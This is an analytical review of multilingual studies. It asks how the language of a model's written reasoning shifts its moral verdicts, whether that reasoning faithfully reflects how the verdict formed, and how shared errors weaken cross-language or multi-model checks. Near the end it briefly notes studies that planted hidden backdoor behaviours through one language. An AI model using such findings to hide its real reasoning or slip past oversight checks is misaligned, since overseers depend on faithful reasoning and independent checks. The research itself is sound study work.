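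## The language of written reasoning and its effect on verdicts

Many models write their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. The model takes this text as input along with the question, so its verdict can depend on both.

One verdict can involve three languages. The question may be in one and the chain of thought in another, while the hidden states lie closest to a third. When Llama-2 answered a French prompt in Chinese, for example, the logit lens showed English words in the intermediate layers. An instruction to think in Chinese directly affects only the chain of thought, so a model could follow it and still compute its verdict in hidden states that resemble English ones.

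Most multilingual tests pair a Chinese question with Chinese reasoning and an English question with English reasoning. If the verdict changes, the cause could be the language of the question or the language of the reasoning.

### Varying the two languages separately

In the experiment behind the paternity-test example, Li and colleagues gave models each story in English and in Chinese and told them to reason in one language or the other, testing all four combinations. They took 847 stories from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 from CMoralEval, a Chinese benchmark. The CMoralEval items were multiple-choice questions, so the researchers rewrote them as personal accounts in the style of the Reddit posts. Language models then translated each set into the other language.

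Nine of the 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Ernie 4.5, completed all four combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning. The researchers tested these four only with matching languages.

Let $Y(s, r)$ be the percentage of stories in which a model finds the author in the wrong, with input language $s$ and reasoning language $r$. The effect of each language is the average change in this percentage when only that language changes:

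$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r} \left|Y(\text{zh}, r) - Y(\text{en}, r)\right|$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \left|Y(s, \text{zh}) - Y(s, \text{en})\right|$$

Suppose that a model gives these shares of "wrong" verdicts:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 40% | 33% |
| Chinese story | 37% | 29% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the share by 7 points for the English stories and 8 for the Chinese ones, an average of 7.5 points. Changing the input language moves it by 3 points with English reasoning and 4 with Chinese, an average of 3.5. A standard test would compare only 40 per cent with 29 per cent, so it could not show how much of the 11-point difference came from each change.

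The actual results resemble this example. Across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share of "wrong" verdicts by 7.16 points on the Reddit stories, while changing the input language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the effects were 6.88 and 3.34 points. In both sets, reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. They were already more lenient than people. On the Reddit stories, the 13 models condemned the author 39.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53.6 per cent for the forum's own users.

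Models differed widely around these averages. Chinese reasoning reduced Ernie's share of "wrong" verdicts from 54.9 to 33.7 per cent on the English versions of the Reddit stories and from 57.4 to 30.9 per cent on the Chinese versions. The average reduction was about 24 points, whereas changing the input language shifted the share by less than 3. Changing either language shifted Claude's verdicts by only 2 or 3 points.

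It is less certain that the reasoning language has twice the effect than that it has the larger effect. The shares that Li and colleagues list for each model average out to effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. These do not match their headline figures, but the reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures. At least one of the listed shares looks wrong. Grok's share on English Reddit stories rises by 19 points when it reasons in Chinese, although only 12 per cent of its verdicts flip. A share can't change by more than the percentage of verdicts that flip unless many verdicts are missing.

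Taking absolute values also produces a small effect where there is none. If 15 per cent of 847 verdicts flipped at random, in either direction, the share of "wrong" verdicts would move by about one point on average. This bias makes up a larger part of the input effect than of the reasoning effect, so it can't explain why the reasoning effect is larger.

### Why the two languages flip about as many verdicts

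The reasoning language does not stand out when one counts flips instead of changes in the overall share. Averaging the researchers' figures for each model gives the following:

| | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of "wrong" verdicts, reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Change in the share of "wrong" verdicts, input language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
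| Verdicts that flip, reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |
| Verdicts that flip, input language | 18.3% | 16.1% |

The most likely explanation is that changing the reasoning language moves verdicts mostly in one direction, while changing the input language moves them more evenly in both. This is an inference from the figures, because Li and colleagues do not report the direction of flips for both languages. If a change flips $F$ per cent of verdicts and lowers the share of "wrong" verdicts by $N$ points, then $(F+N)/2$ per cent went from "wrong" to "acceptable" and $(F-N)/2$ per cent went the other way. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language would flip 12.5 per cent of verdicts in one direction and 5.3 per cent in the other, and changing the input language would flip 10.9 and 7.4 per cent.

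The researchers do report which way verdicts flipped when the reasoning language changed. Of 2,518 flips, 68 per cent went from "wrong" to "acceptable", close to the 70 per cent that this calculation implies. A regression on all the verdicts also found that Chinese reasoning consistently made them more lenient in both sets of stories. Chinese input caused no significant shift in either direction, partly because it made some models harsher and others more lenient.

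In the threshold model, the reasoning language mostly shifts the threshold, while the input language mostly reorders the cases. This would make sense if Chinese reasoning makes a model more forgiving in general, while a Chinese version of a story changes how the model interprets that particular story, for better or worse.

The two changes also tend to affect the same stories. Li and colleagues estimate that either change alone would reverse the verdict in about half of the unstable Reddit stories. The estimate is indirect because it compares overall flip rates instead of following individual stories through the four combinations. Still, stories close to the threshold should be sensitive to almost any change.

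### Similar priorities, different severity

To find out whether models also changed what they care about, Li and colleagues had five language models rate every story on six concerns from Moral Foundations Theory: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. A score of +2 means that the concern guides the story's author, and −2 that the author acts against it. They split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit stories mostly concern families and the Chinese ones workplaces and public life. They then fitted this formula for each model and each combination of languages:

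$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d x_d$$

$P$ is the probability of a "wrong" verdict and $x_d$ is the story's score for concern $d$. The weight $\beta_d$ measures how much that concern affects the verdict, and $\beta_0$ sets the severity for a story that scores zero on every concern.

On the English Reddit stories, for example, Ernie's $\beta_0$ was 0.218 when it reasoned in English and −0.729 when it reasoned in Chinese, so its probability of condemning a neutral story fell from 55 to 33 per cent. Its weight for care barely changed, from −0.76 to −0.75, so an author's care counted in their favour about equally in both languages. Across the models, the seven weights ranked similarly in both languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues describe this as a drift in calibration, not values.

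The weight for care helps to stabilize the rankings. It is close to −1 in most models, far larger in magnitude than the weights listed for purity and family authority, so its rank nearly always stays the same. But if the other six weights were shuffled at random, that fixed rank would give an average correlation of only about 0.38, so the care weight alone does not explain most of the stability.

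The weights did change somewhat. On the Reddit stories, the overall severity $\beta_0$ changed twice as much with the reasoning language as with the input language, while the weights for equality, purity and both kinds of authority changed more with the input language. This supports the inference about flips, because changing the weights makes some stories look worse and others better. The purity ratings are the least reliable of the six, and human annotators also found purity hard to rate consistently.

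*One Model, Many Morals* found less stable priorities, with duty-based reasons first in Hindi and utilitarian reasons first in the other languages. The two studies do not conflict on English and Chinese, the languages they share, since the same theory led in both. They measured priorities differently, one from a model's written explanations and the other from the pattern of its verdicts. *MET* criticizes *One Model, Many Morals* for using short, directly translated scenarios, which might make the results more sensitive to how single words are translated.

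Priorities can change in individual stories even when the averages are stable. In one Reddit story, a woman learns that her brother has a secret daughter and tells their parents. When the story and reasoning were in English, a model condemned her for violating his privacy, but when both were in Chinese, it excused her because she acted out of concern for the family. In a story from the Chinese set, the administrator of a discussion forum deletes every controversial thread. The English reasoning treated this as censorship, and the Chinese reasoning as keeping order. The researchers chose these cases because the priorities shifted so much, and conclude that reasoning language can activate different moral frameworks. This conclusion goes further than their statistics, which mostly show a change in severity.

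### What else changes with the reasoning language

Li and colleagues controlled the reasoning language with a sentence telling the model that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thinks only in that language. That sentence could also affect the verdict in ways other than by changing the reasoning language.

When told to, models almost always reasoned in Chinese about English stories, but many did not reason in English about Chinese stories. Six models complied more than 90 per cent of the time, DeepSeek and Grok about three quarters of the time, and Ernie in 37 per cent of the Reddit stories and none of the Chinese ones. In the six compliant models, the effect of reasoning language was 5.17 points and the effect of input language was 3.54, a ratio of about 1.5. In the other three, the effects were 10.71 and 3.13 points. So part of the overall twofold difference between the effects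 comes from the models that followed the instruction least.

On the Chinese-language versions of the Chinese stories, Ernie condemned 43.6 per cent of the authors when told to think in English and 31.5 per cent when told to think in Chinese, although according to the compliance figures it reasoned in Chinese both times. The language of the reasoning therefore can't explain the 12-point difference. The claim to be a native English speaker is an obvious possible explanation.

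**Persona.** The researchers tested this possibility on three models with 30 stories. They compared the usual Chinese instruction with one that told the model to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. With the second instruction, the share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0 to 36.7 per cent for Ernie, from 28.6 to 25.0 for Qwen and from 11.5 to 7.7 for Claude. These drops seem to correspond to four stories for Ernie and one each for the other two, so the experiment can't establish how much of the effect comes from a persona. It suggests, though, that telling a model to keep the same standards is not enough to remove the effect.

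Chinese chains of thought had about a quarter as many characters as English ones, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts, so less deliberation could explain some of the leniency. But character counts exaggerate the difference, because Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing. "Comfort" has seven letters and its equivalent 安慰 has two characters, so a complete Chinese translation of an English chain might also be about a quarter of its length. Counting the steps in each argument would be a better comparison.

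The researchers asked for natural, colloquial translations with cultural adaptation, so the Chinese stories differ from the English ones in more than language. In one, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In another, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" in English "lies flat" at home in Chinese, slang for having given up on effort, and a reader could easily judge her more harshly for that. Such changes would increase the effect of the input language, so they can't explain why the effect of the reasoning language is larger.

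The researchers also repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate. Across the eight models with complete results, the reasoning effect averaged 7.79 points and the input effect 3.35. Ernie's reasoning effect was 27.88 points, and without Ernie the averages would be about 4.9 and 2.9. The two effects were nearly equal for GLM, GPT-OSS, Grok and Qwen, and the input language mattered more for Claude. The reasoning language thus has a large effect on some models, but little or no more effect than the input language on others.

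### Forcing a model to reason in a given language

Writing the first words of a model's chain of thought is a stronger way to set its language than giving the model an instruction. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. For German, the inserted opening was a statement that the model would begin to think in German, and the model continued from there. The table shows results for two open models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

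| Model | Question language | Reasoning in that language after an instruction | Correct after an instruction | Reasoning in that language after an inserted opening | Correct after an inserted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-14B | German | 17% | 66% | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | Bengali | 2% | 56% | 94% | 34% |
| R1-Llama-70B | German | 5% | 78% | 81% | 76% |
| R1-Llama-70B | Bengali | 1% | 51% | 91% | 62% |

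When the models ignored the instruction, they usually reasoned in English. The inserted opening changed the language but often reduced accuracy, as it did for the smaller model in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between language control and performance, as does the subtitle of *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025). However, the 70-billion-parameter model answered more questions correctly with the inserted opening in nine of the 15 languages.

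A model may also reason in a language that nobody asked for. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, a model given German questions and told to think in Spanish produced 46 per cent of its reasoning in Spanish, 38 per cent in English and 15 per cent in Chinese.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied question language and reasoning language separately on school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the same design Li and colleagues applied to moral stories. One of its methods let the model finish reasoning in English, then added the word "Wait" in another language so the model would continue in that language.

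Mathematics problems have right answers, so it is easy to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is forced to reason in a particular language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning in the input language lowers accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks but improves it on culturally grounded ones. Moral dilemmas require careful reasoning about who did what and also depend on cultural norms, so reasoning in the input language could make verdicts either worse or better.

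*MET* measured this drawback on moral dilemmas. Its benchmark has 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi, Korean and Malay, with details adapted to each culture rather than translated directly, so "Amazon" might become "Naver" in Korean. Each situation describes characters and their values, and the model has to say whether an action is acceptable from one character's point of view. It can also answer "ambiguous". The character's values determine the correct answer, so scoring doesn't require deciding which moral view is right.

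Forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its average F1 score by 2.17 points out of 100. The researchers then had the model answer synthetic dilemmas with the same structure and trained it only on the chains of thought that led to the correct answer. The training data kept the same share of "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" answers and had the same number of examples in each language.

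After training, the share of reasoning in the user's language rose from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent in most languages, even without an inserted opening. The trained model scored 1.23 points higher than the original model reasoning in whatever language it chose, and 2.02 points higher with the inserted opening. Hindi was an exception, where the original model did best when its reasoning language was not controlled. The gains are small, but they show that models score lower when reasoning in the user's language largely because they lack practice.

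*MET* also gives the model a list of 37 moral considerations, such as contractarianism and care for stakeholders, and asks it to choose the relevant ones before reasoning. On this benchmark, the list alone did not help Qwen3-4B, which scored 58.75 with it and 58.81 without it. Training raised the score to 61.37 without the list and 62.80 with it, so most of the improvement came from training.

This method would not settle the paternity-test dilemma, because nobody knows which chains of thought to keep. *MET* also measures accuracy in each language, not agreement between languages, so it doesn't show whether better reasoning in Hindi and Korean makes answers in the two languages agree more often.

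### Whether the verdict forms in the written reasoning

The language of a model's reasoning can affect its verdict through the content of that reasoning only if the verdict is not fixed before the model writes the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing 13,017 pairs of answers to the Reddit stories. The model and input language were the same within each pair, and only the reasoning language differed.

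| Pairs | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 19.34% |
| Quarter with the most similar reasoning | 14.47% |
| Pairs in the top quarter for both reasoning and explanation | 2.93% |

Flips are less common when the content of the reasoning is similar, so the researchers conclude that content matters. Some flips remain, so they conclude that something else must also contribute. The drop to 2.93 per cent is weaker evidence for the first conclusion than it seems. Models had to give their judgment before the explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict, and two explanations that defend opposite verdicts will rarely be similar. In the researchers' regression, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of explanations predicted a flip rate 17 points lower, but the same increase in the similarity of reasoning predicted a rate only 2 points lower.

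The figure for reasoning alone is therefore more informative, and it fell by only a quarter. About one verdict in seven still flipped when the reasoning was very similar. These verdicts may have formed partly outside the written reasoning, or the similarity score may have missed the one sentence that decided the case.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested directly whether models reach an answer before they write it. They gave three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters mathematical problems in 11 languages, and inserted an opening to keep the reasoning in the language of the question. They then cut each chain of thought after 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, and made the model answer immediately. A correct answer from a short fragment may mean that the model had computed it internally, which the researchers call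 latent reasoning. It may also mean that the fragment already contained the answer, so they corrected for this:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

$a(r)$ is the accuracy when the model has a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and $g(r)$ is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible text. If accuracy is 60 per cent halfway through and a quarter of those correct answers already appear in the text, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The score averages these contributions over the whole chain.

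On school mathematics, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in Swahili. In English, French and Chinese, the models answered around a fifth of these problems correctly without written reasoning. On competition problems, the largest model's score fell to 0.06 in English, 0.03 in Chinese and zero in Swahili. Models seem to compute answers to easy problems internally, more so in languages with a lot of training text, but they need to write out their reasoning for hard ones.

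Some of the early answers came from memory. When the researchers changed one number in problems that a model had solved without reasoning, the model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on roughly 30 per cent of the problems. The 30 per cent figure somewhat overstates memorization, because the change left the correct answer the same in around a tenth of the problems.

With the logit lens, the correct number rose through the ranking in nearly the same layers in every language, and hidden states in languages with a lot of training text were closest to the English ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an English-centred latent reasoning process. The evidence fits that interpretation but does not establish it. The answers were the same digits in all 11 languages, which would make the rankings look alike however the model reached them. The researchers also read the hidden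 states without changing them. Patching an English state into a Swahili run would show whether the later layers can use it.

If moral verdicts form the same way, reasoning in Chinese may sometimes only restate a verdict that the model reached in English-like states. The reasoning language would then have little effect on easy cases and more on close ones, where the model has to weigh the considerations in writing. Li and colleagues' finding that verdicts on unstable stories often flip under either change would fit this, but none of these studies tested it by cutting a moral chain of thought short.

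Researchers can also put an error into the reasoning and see whether the answer follows it. If it does, the answer depends on the written text, and the chain of thought is more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning on school mathematics problems. R1-Qwen-32B then gave the wrong number in 12 per cent of cases in English and 40 to 61 per cent in the other languages. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no such gap and gave the wrong number in 56 per cent of cases in English, so a larger model may ignore errors in English because it can work out the answer without the text.

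In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) link this to how much a model knows in each language. They gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions about knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, the change noticeably lowered the probability of the model's answer in 4 per cent of cases in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. On mathematics and logic, the average effect did not tend to be larger in languages with less training text. The researchers propose that a model ignores a mistake in its reasoning when it can recall the answer, and follows the reasoning when it can't.

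Only 35 per cent of the Yoruba outputs contained valid reasoning and an answer, compared with 97 per cent in English. This weakens the comparison because the valid Yoruba outputs may not be typical, although the trend on knowledge questions remained when the researchers compared the same questions across languages.

English and Chinese should differ much less. In the researchers' trend, the share of answers that depend on the reasoning rises by 4.4 percentage points for every tenfold drop in available text. Their web corpus has about a twelfth as much Chinese text as English, so the predicted difference is about 5 points. It is unclear whether this trend applies to moral questions. The model may judge a familiar wrong, such as stealing from a friend, much as it recalls a fact, but it may have to work out an answer to the paternity-test dilemma.

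Swapping chains of thought between languages is the most direct test of whether the written reasoning determines the answer. Zhao and colleagues did this with R1-Qwen-14B on school mathematics. The model's accuracy on Telugu questions rose to 87 per cent when it used reasoning from the Chinese version of the same problem, and its accuracy on Chinese questions fell to 40 per cent when it used reasoning from the Telugu version. The answer therefore depended largely on the written reasoning, but the question's language also mattered. With Swahili reasoning, the model got 33 per cent of the English questions right and 26 per cent of the Swahili ones. Translating the Swahili reasoning into English before inserting it usually helped, which suggests that the model uses English text better even when the content is the same.

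The same swap would work for moral stories and would avoid the problem of personas. A researcher would take a Chinese story whose author a model condemns when it reasons in English and excuses when it reasons in Chinese. They would translate the English reasoning into Chinese, remove any sentence that states the verdict, and insert the rest into the Chinese run. If the model now condemns the author, the arguments changed the verdict. If it still excuses the author, the original difference came from the language itself or from a verdict the model reached before it began to write.

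## Correlated errors across languages

Suppose that a model condemns the parents in the paternity story in all six languages. Nobody has patched its hidden states or swapped its chains of thought, so the matching verdicts are the only evidence. A sceptic can argue that six of them are worth little more than one:

1. Agreement supports a verdict only so far as the errors in the different languages are independent.
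2. One model's languages share much of their computation, so their errors are not independent.
3. Agreement between them therefore adds little.

### What unanimity is worth

Take a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and a model that finds it 80 per cent of the time in each of six languages. If the errors are independent, all six verdicts are right with probability $0.8^6 \approx 0.262$ and all six are wrong with probability $0.2^6 = 0.000064$. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right is then

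$$\frac{0.8^6}{0.8^6 + 0.2^6} \approx 0.9998$$

Now suppose that for 90 per cent of questions the model forms one verdict upstream and passes it to all six languages, and that each language judges separately for the rest. Each language is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the chance that a unanimous verdict is right falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8^6}{(0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8^6) + (0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2^6)} \approx 0.806$$

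Five more languages have added about half a percentage point. Other shares give these results:

| Questions with one upstream verdict | How often all six agree | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.2% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 27.0% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 63.1% | 84.1% |
| 90% | 92.6% | 80.6% |

Most of the loss in reliability comes from a small amount of sharing. If the model uses a single shared verdict in every language on just one question in a hundred, the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong rises about thirtyfold. The table also shows that unanimity is the weakest evidence of a correct verdict where it is most common. A researcher who finds that a model gives the same verdict in every language on 93 per cent of questions can't tell from that figure whether the verdicts are shared or independent, because six independent verdicts that were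 each right 98.8 per cent of the time would agree just as often.

A common summary of such dependence is the effective number of votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes the formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters and $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example above, $r$ equals the share of questions with one upstream verdict. Six votes count as 1.09 independent votes when $r = 0.9$ and as 1.7 when $r = 0.5$. The effective number of votes never exceeds $1/r$, however many languages a researcher adds.

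Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. All nine models chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they all agreed.

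The effective number measures how much the vote count varies, so a unanimous vote can be stronger or weaker evidence than that many independent votes. In the example with $r = 0.5$, 1.7 independent votes would make a verdict about 92 per cent likely to be right, but the table gives 84 per cent. Kohli's unanimous items were right more often than the roughly 84 per cent expected from about two independent votes by such models. Easy questions that everyone gets right also create correlation, but unanimity on those is harmless.

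So the sceptic's first premise holds with one amendment. Correlated errors don't stop agreement from ruling out the errors that are *not* shared.

### Programs that failed together

Decades ago, software engineers tried having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Some also proposed testing programs without an answer key, by running two versions on thousands of cases and treating the output as correct whenever they matched. People use cross-lingual agreement on moral questions in the same way, which likewise assumes that the answers being compared rarely share the same error.

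*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with one another. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

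Every program was right on more than 99 per cent of the cases, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of them. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

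Comparing the programs' outputs would still have caught most failures. By Knight and Leveson's counts, exactly one program failed on some 15,200 cases, and the other 26 would have exposed it. No more than eight failed on any one case, so a majority of all 27 would always have been right. Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only one application, and that voting may still work but be less reliable than the theory predicts. Advocates of the method disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

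The students shared no code, but a model uses the same parameters for all six languages. One would therefore expect its errors to coincide across languages more often than the students' did, though how much more often has to be measured.

### Measuring shared errors in one model

A raw agreement rate is no use for this, because two accurate voters agree often even if their errors have nothing in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure named error consistency, which corrects for this:

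$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1 - a_1)(1 - a_2)$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both voters are right or both are wrong, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two languages that are each right 80 per cent of the time should match on 68 per cent of questions by chance. If they match on 84 per cent, $k$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. For two equally accurate languages, $k$ equals $r$ in the formula for effective votes.

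However, the formula requires accuracies, which can't be measured without an answer key. In the study of multilingual judges described earlier, GPT-6.1's judgments in other languages matched its English ones 97.8 per cent of the time. If each judgment was a yes or a no, $k$ would be about 0.88 if 90 per cent of them were right in every language, but zero if 98.9 per cent were right, because chance alone would then produce that much agreement.

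Goel and colleagues add two refinements in a measure they call CAPA. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities of option $o$ for the two voters. A verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" leaves only one way to be mistaken, so the first refinement changes nothing for moral questions of that kind. The second does matter for a comparison of languages. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with a probability of 0.90, but gave the same word only 0.13 after the German version of the sentence.

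Questions with several wrong options show directly whether a model repeats its mistakes across languages. Lim and colleagues counted how often a model that chose a wrong answer in one language chose the same wrong answer in another. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the share was 28 per cent in reading comprehension, 44 per cent on exam questions and 39 per cent on a commonsense test. With three wrong options and accuracy of about 50 per cent, independent errors would match in only 16 or 17 per cent of cases, so the model repeated its mistakes more often than chance would predict.

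The same results allow a rough estimate of $r$. When the model was right in one language, it was right in another 60 to 66 per cent of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.17 to 0.35. Six languages would then count as two or three votes, compared with 1.09 in the sceptic's example. But the model is small and was often guessing, and many of the reading test's 122 languages have little training text. Independent guesses lower the correlation without adding evidence. A stronger model guesses less, so its remaining errors may coincide more.

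Other tests make accidental matches unlikely. Lai and Nissim (2024), in *mCoT*, used school mathematics in 11 languages, where the answer can be any whole number. For languages $x$ and $y$, they defined incorrect consistency as

$$IC(x,y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{xy}}{W_x} + \frac{W_{xy}}{W_y}\right)$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the numbers of wrong answers in each language and $W_{xy}$ is the number of problems with the same wrong answer in both. If a model makes 50 errors in Spanish and 100 in Swahili, and 20 of them are identical, the score is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. In most of the eight models, the scores were higher among well-resourced languages and among poorly resourced ones than between the two groups. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a benchmark about collaboration between companies, an answer has four fields and all must be right. Gemma 3 12B gave the same wrong answer in both test languages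 for 38.8 per cent of the questions and two different wrong answers for 43.3 per cent. When it failed in both languages, then, it failed identically nearly half the time. Three Qwen models gave the same wrong answer in both languages for 21.5 to 26.2 per cent of questions.

*MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, interprets identical errors as a sign of shared representations. Such errors fit that interpretation but don't prove it. A model that prefers option A when unsure will repeat mistakes in every language without any shared understanding of the question. Some questions also invite a particular mistake, and Knight and Leveson's students made the same errors even though they worked separately.

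There is also evidence of independence between languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning in seven languages, using only pairs in which both answers were right. The individual steps matched much less well than a comparison of whole responses suggested, and two English answers to paraphrases of one question shared more steps than an English answer and its counterpart in another language. The researchers make no claim about hidden computation, but reasoning that takes different steps could at least go wrong in different places.

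Voting across languages can improve accuracy modestly. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (2025), Gemma 2 9B solved 90.8 per cent of 250 school problems when 11 languages voted and 88.0 per cent when ten English answers voted, a gain of seven problems. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that on hard science questions a multilingual vote beat an English one only with well-chosen languages, and did worse with random ones. In *When Languages Disagree*, the chance that at least one answer was right kept growing with the number of languages, but soon stopped growing with repeated answers in one language. A majority vote captured little of that benefit. The languages make different mistakes, but the votes alone don't show which language is right.

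Researchers also need to compare any gain in agreement between languages with the gain within one language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested models that operate software tools and found that voting over a model's five attempts raised agreement between languages by about 0.05, but agreement within a language by more than 0.07.

### Errors introduced through one language

A stronger test of the second premise is to introduce an error into a model through one language and check whether it appears in the others, as it should if the languages share computation.

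Researchers have mostly tested edits to facts. A knowledge edit changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as a different capital for a country. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023), which describes itself as the first study of the subject, found that existing methods did not easily carry an edit from one language to another, but an edit in one language could disturb unrelated answers in others.

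*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds two reasons why an edit made in one language can fail in another. For example, an edit made in English may barely change the model's hidden states for a Hindi question, or it may change them in a different direction from the one a Hindi edit would require. The second problem persisted in every layer the researchers tried. Bringing the languages' representations closer together helped edits spread but didn't reliably make them succeed.

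Shared concepts may not lead to shared errors. The patching experiments showed that a model can use a French concept in a Chinese answer, but a new fact about that concept added in one language often doesn't carry over to others. The editing results cover only one family of methods, however, and an edit of a single fact is much shallower than what a model learns from thousands of documents.

Training experiments also give mixed results. The damage from Zhou and colleagues' corrupted training in Indonesian spread to Vietnamese but hardly to English. Security researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models through one or two languages. These behaviours appeared in most of the other languages in *TuBA* (2024), but spread weakly or unevenly in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025).

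An error that enters late and through one language therefore often stays in that language, and comparison with other languages can catch it. The second premise is too strong as a general claim about errors.

### Errors that disagreement exposes

Some errors arise in a single language, and others arise in what the languages share. Suppose that a shared judgment is right 85 per cent of the time, and that each language independently distorts it in 7 per cent of cases. Each language is then right about 80 per cent of the time, as before. When six languages agree, their verdict is right 85 per cent of the time, because unanimity removes practically all the distortions but none of the shared mistakes. A verdict on which a hundred languages agreed would also be right 85 per cent of the time.

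Distortions of this kind include the entry and exit failures that Lu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues traced. Some examples are small enough to miss on a first reading:

- In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a model that reasoned in English about a question in another language took "he sent two letters to each of them" to mean two letters in total.
- *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a mathematics problem in which every *second* glass is cheaper. The German version, by a human translator, made every *additional* glass cheaper.
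- *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a moral question whose answer options judge two acts at once. In Slovenian, "not wrong, wrong" and "not wrong, not wrong" became the same text, so no model could reliably pick the right one.

The last two are faults in the test, not in the model. Disagreement reveals both kinds of fault but doesn't distinguish between them. In the German example, the researchers found the fault only by reading the question.

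Suppose the model has learned the mistaken rule that people who pay may attach any condition they like to their help, and that this rule is encoded in the middle layers that all the languages share. It will then judge in the parents' favor in English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and a translator will find nothing wrong with any of the six verdicts. The model may well be most consistent on the stories where it applies the rule most confidently.

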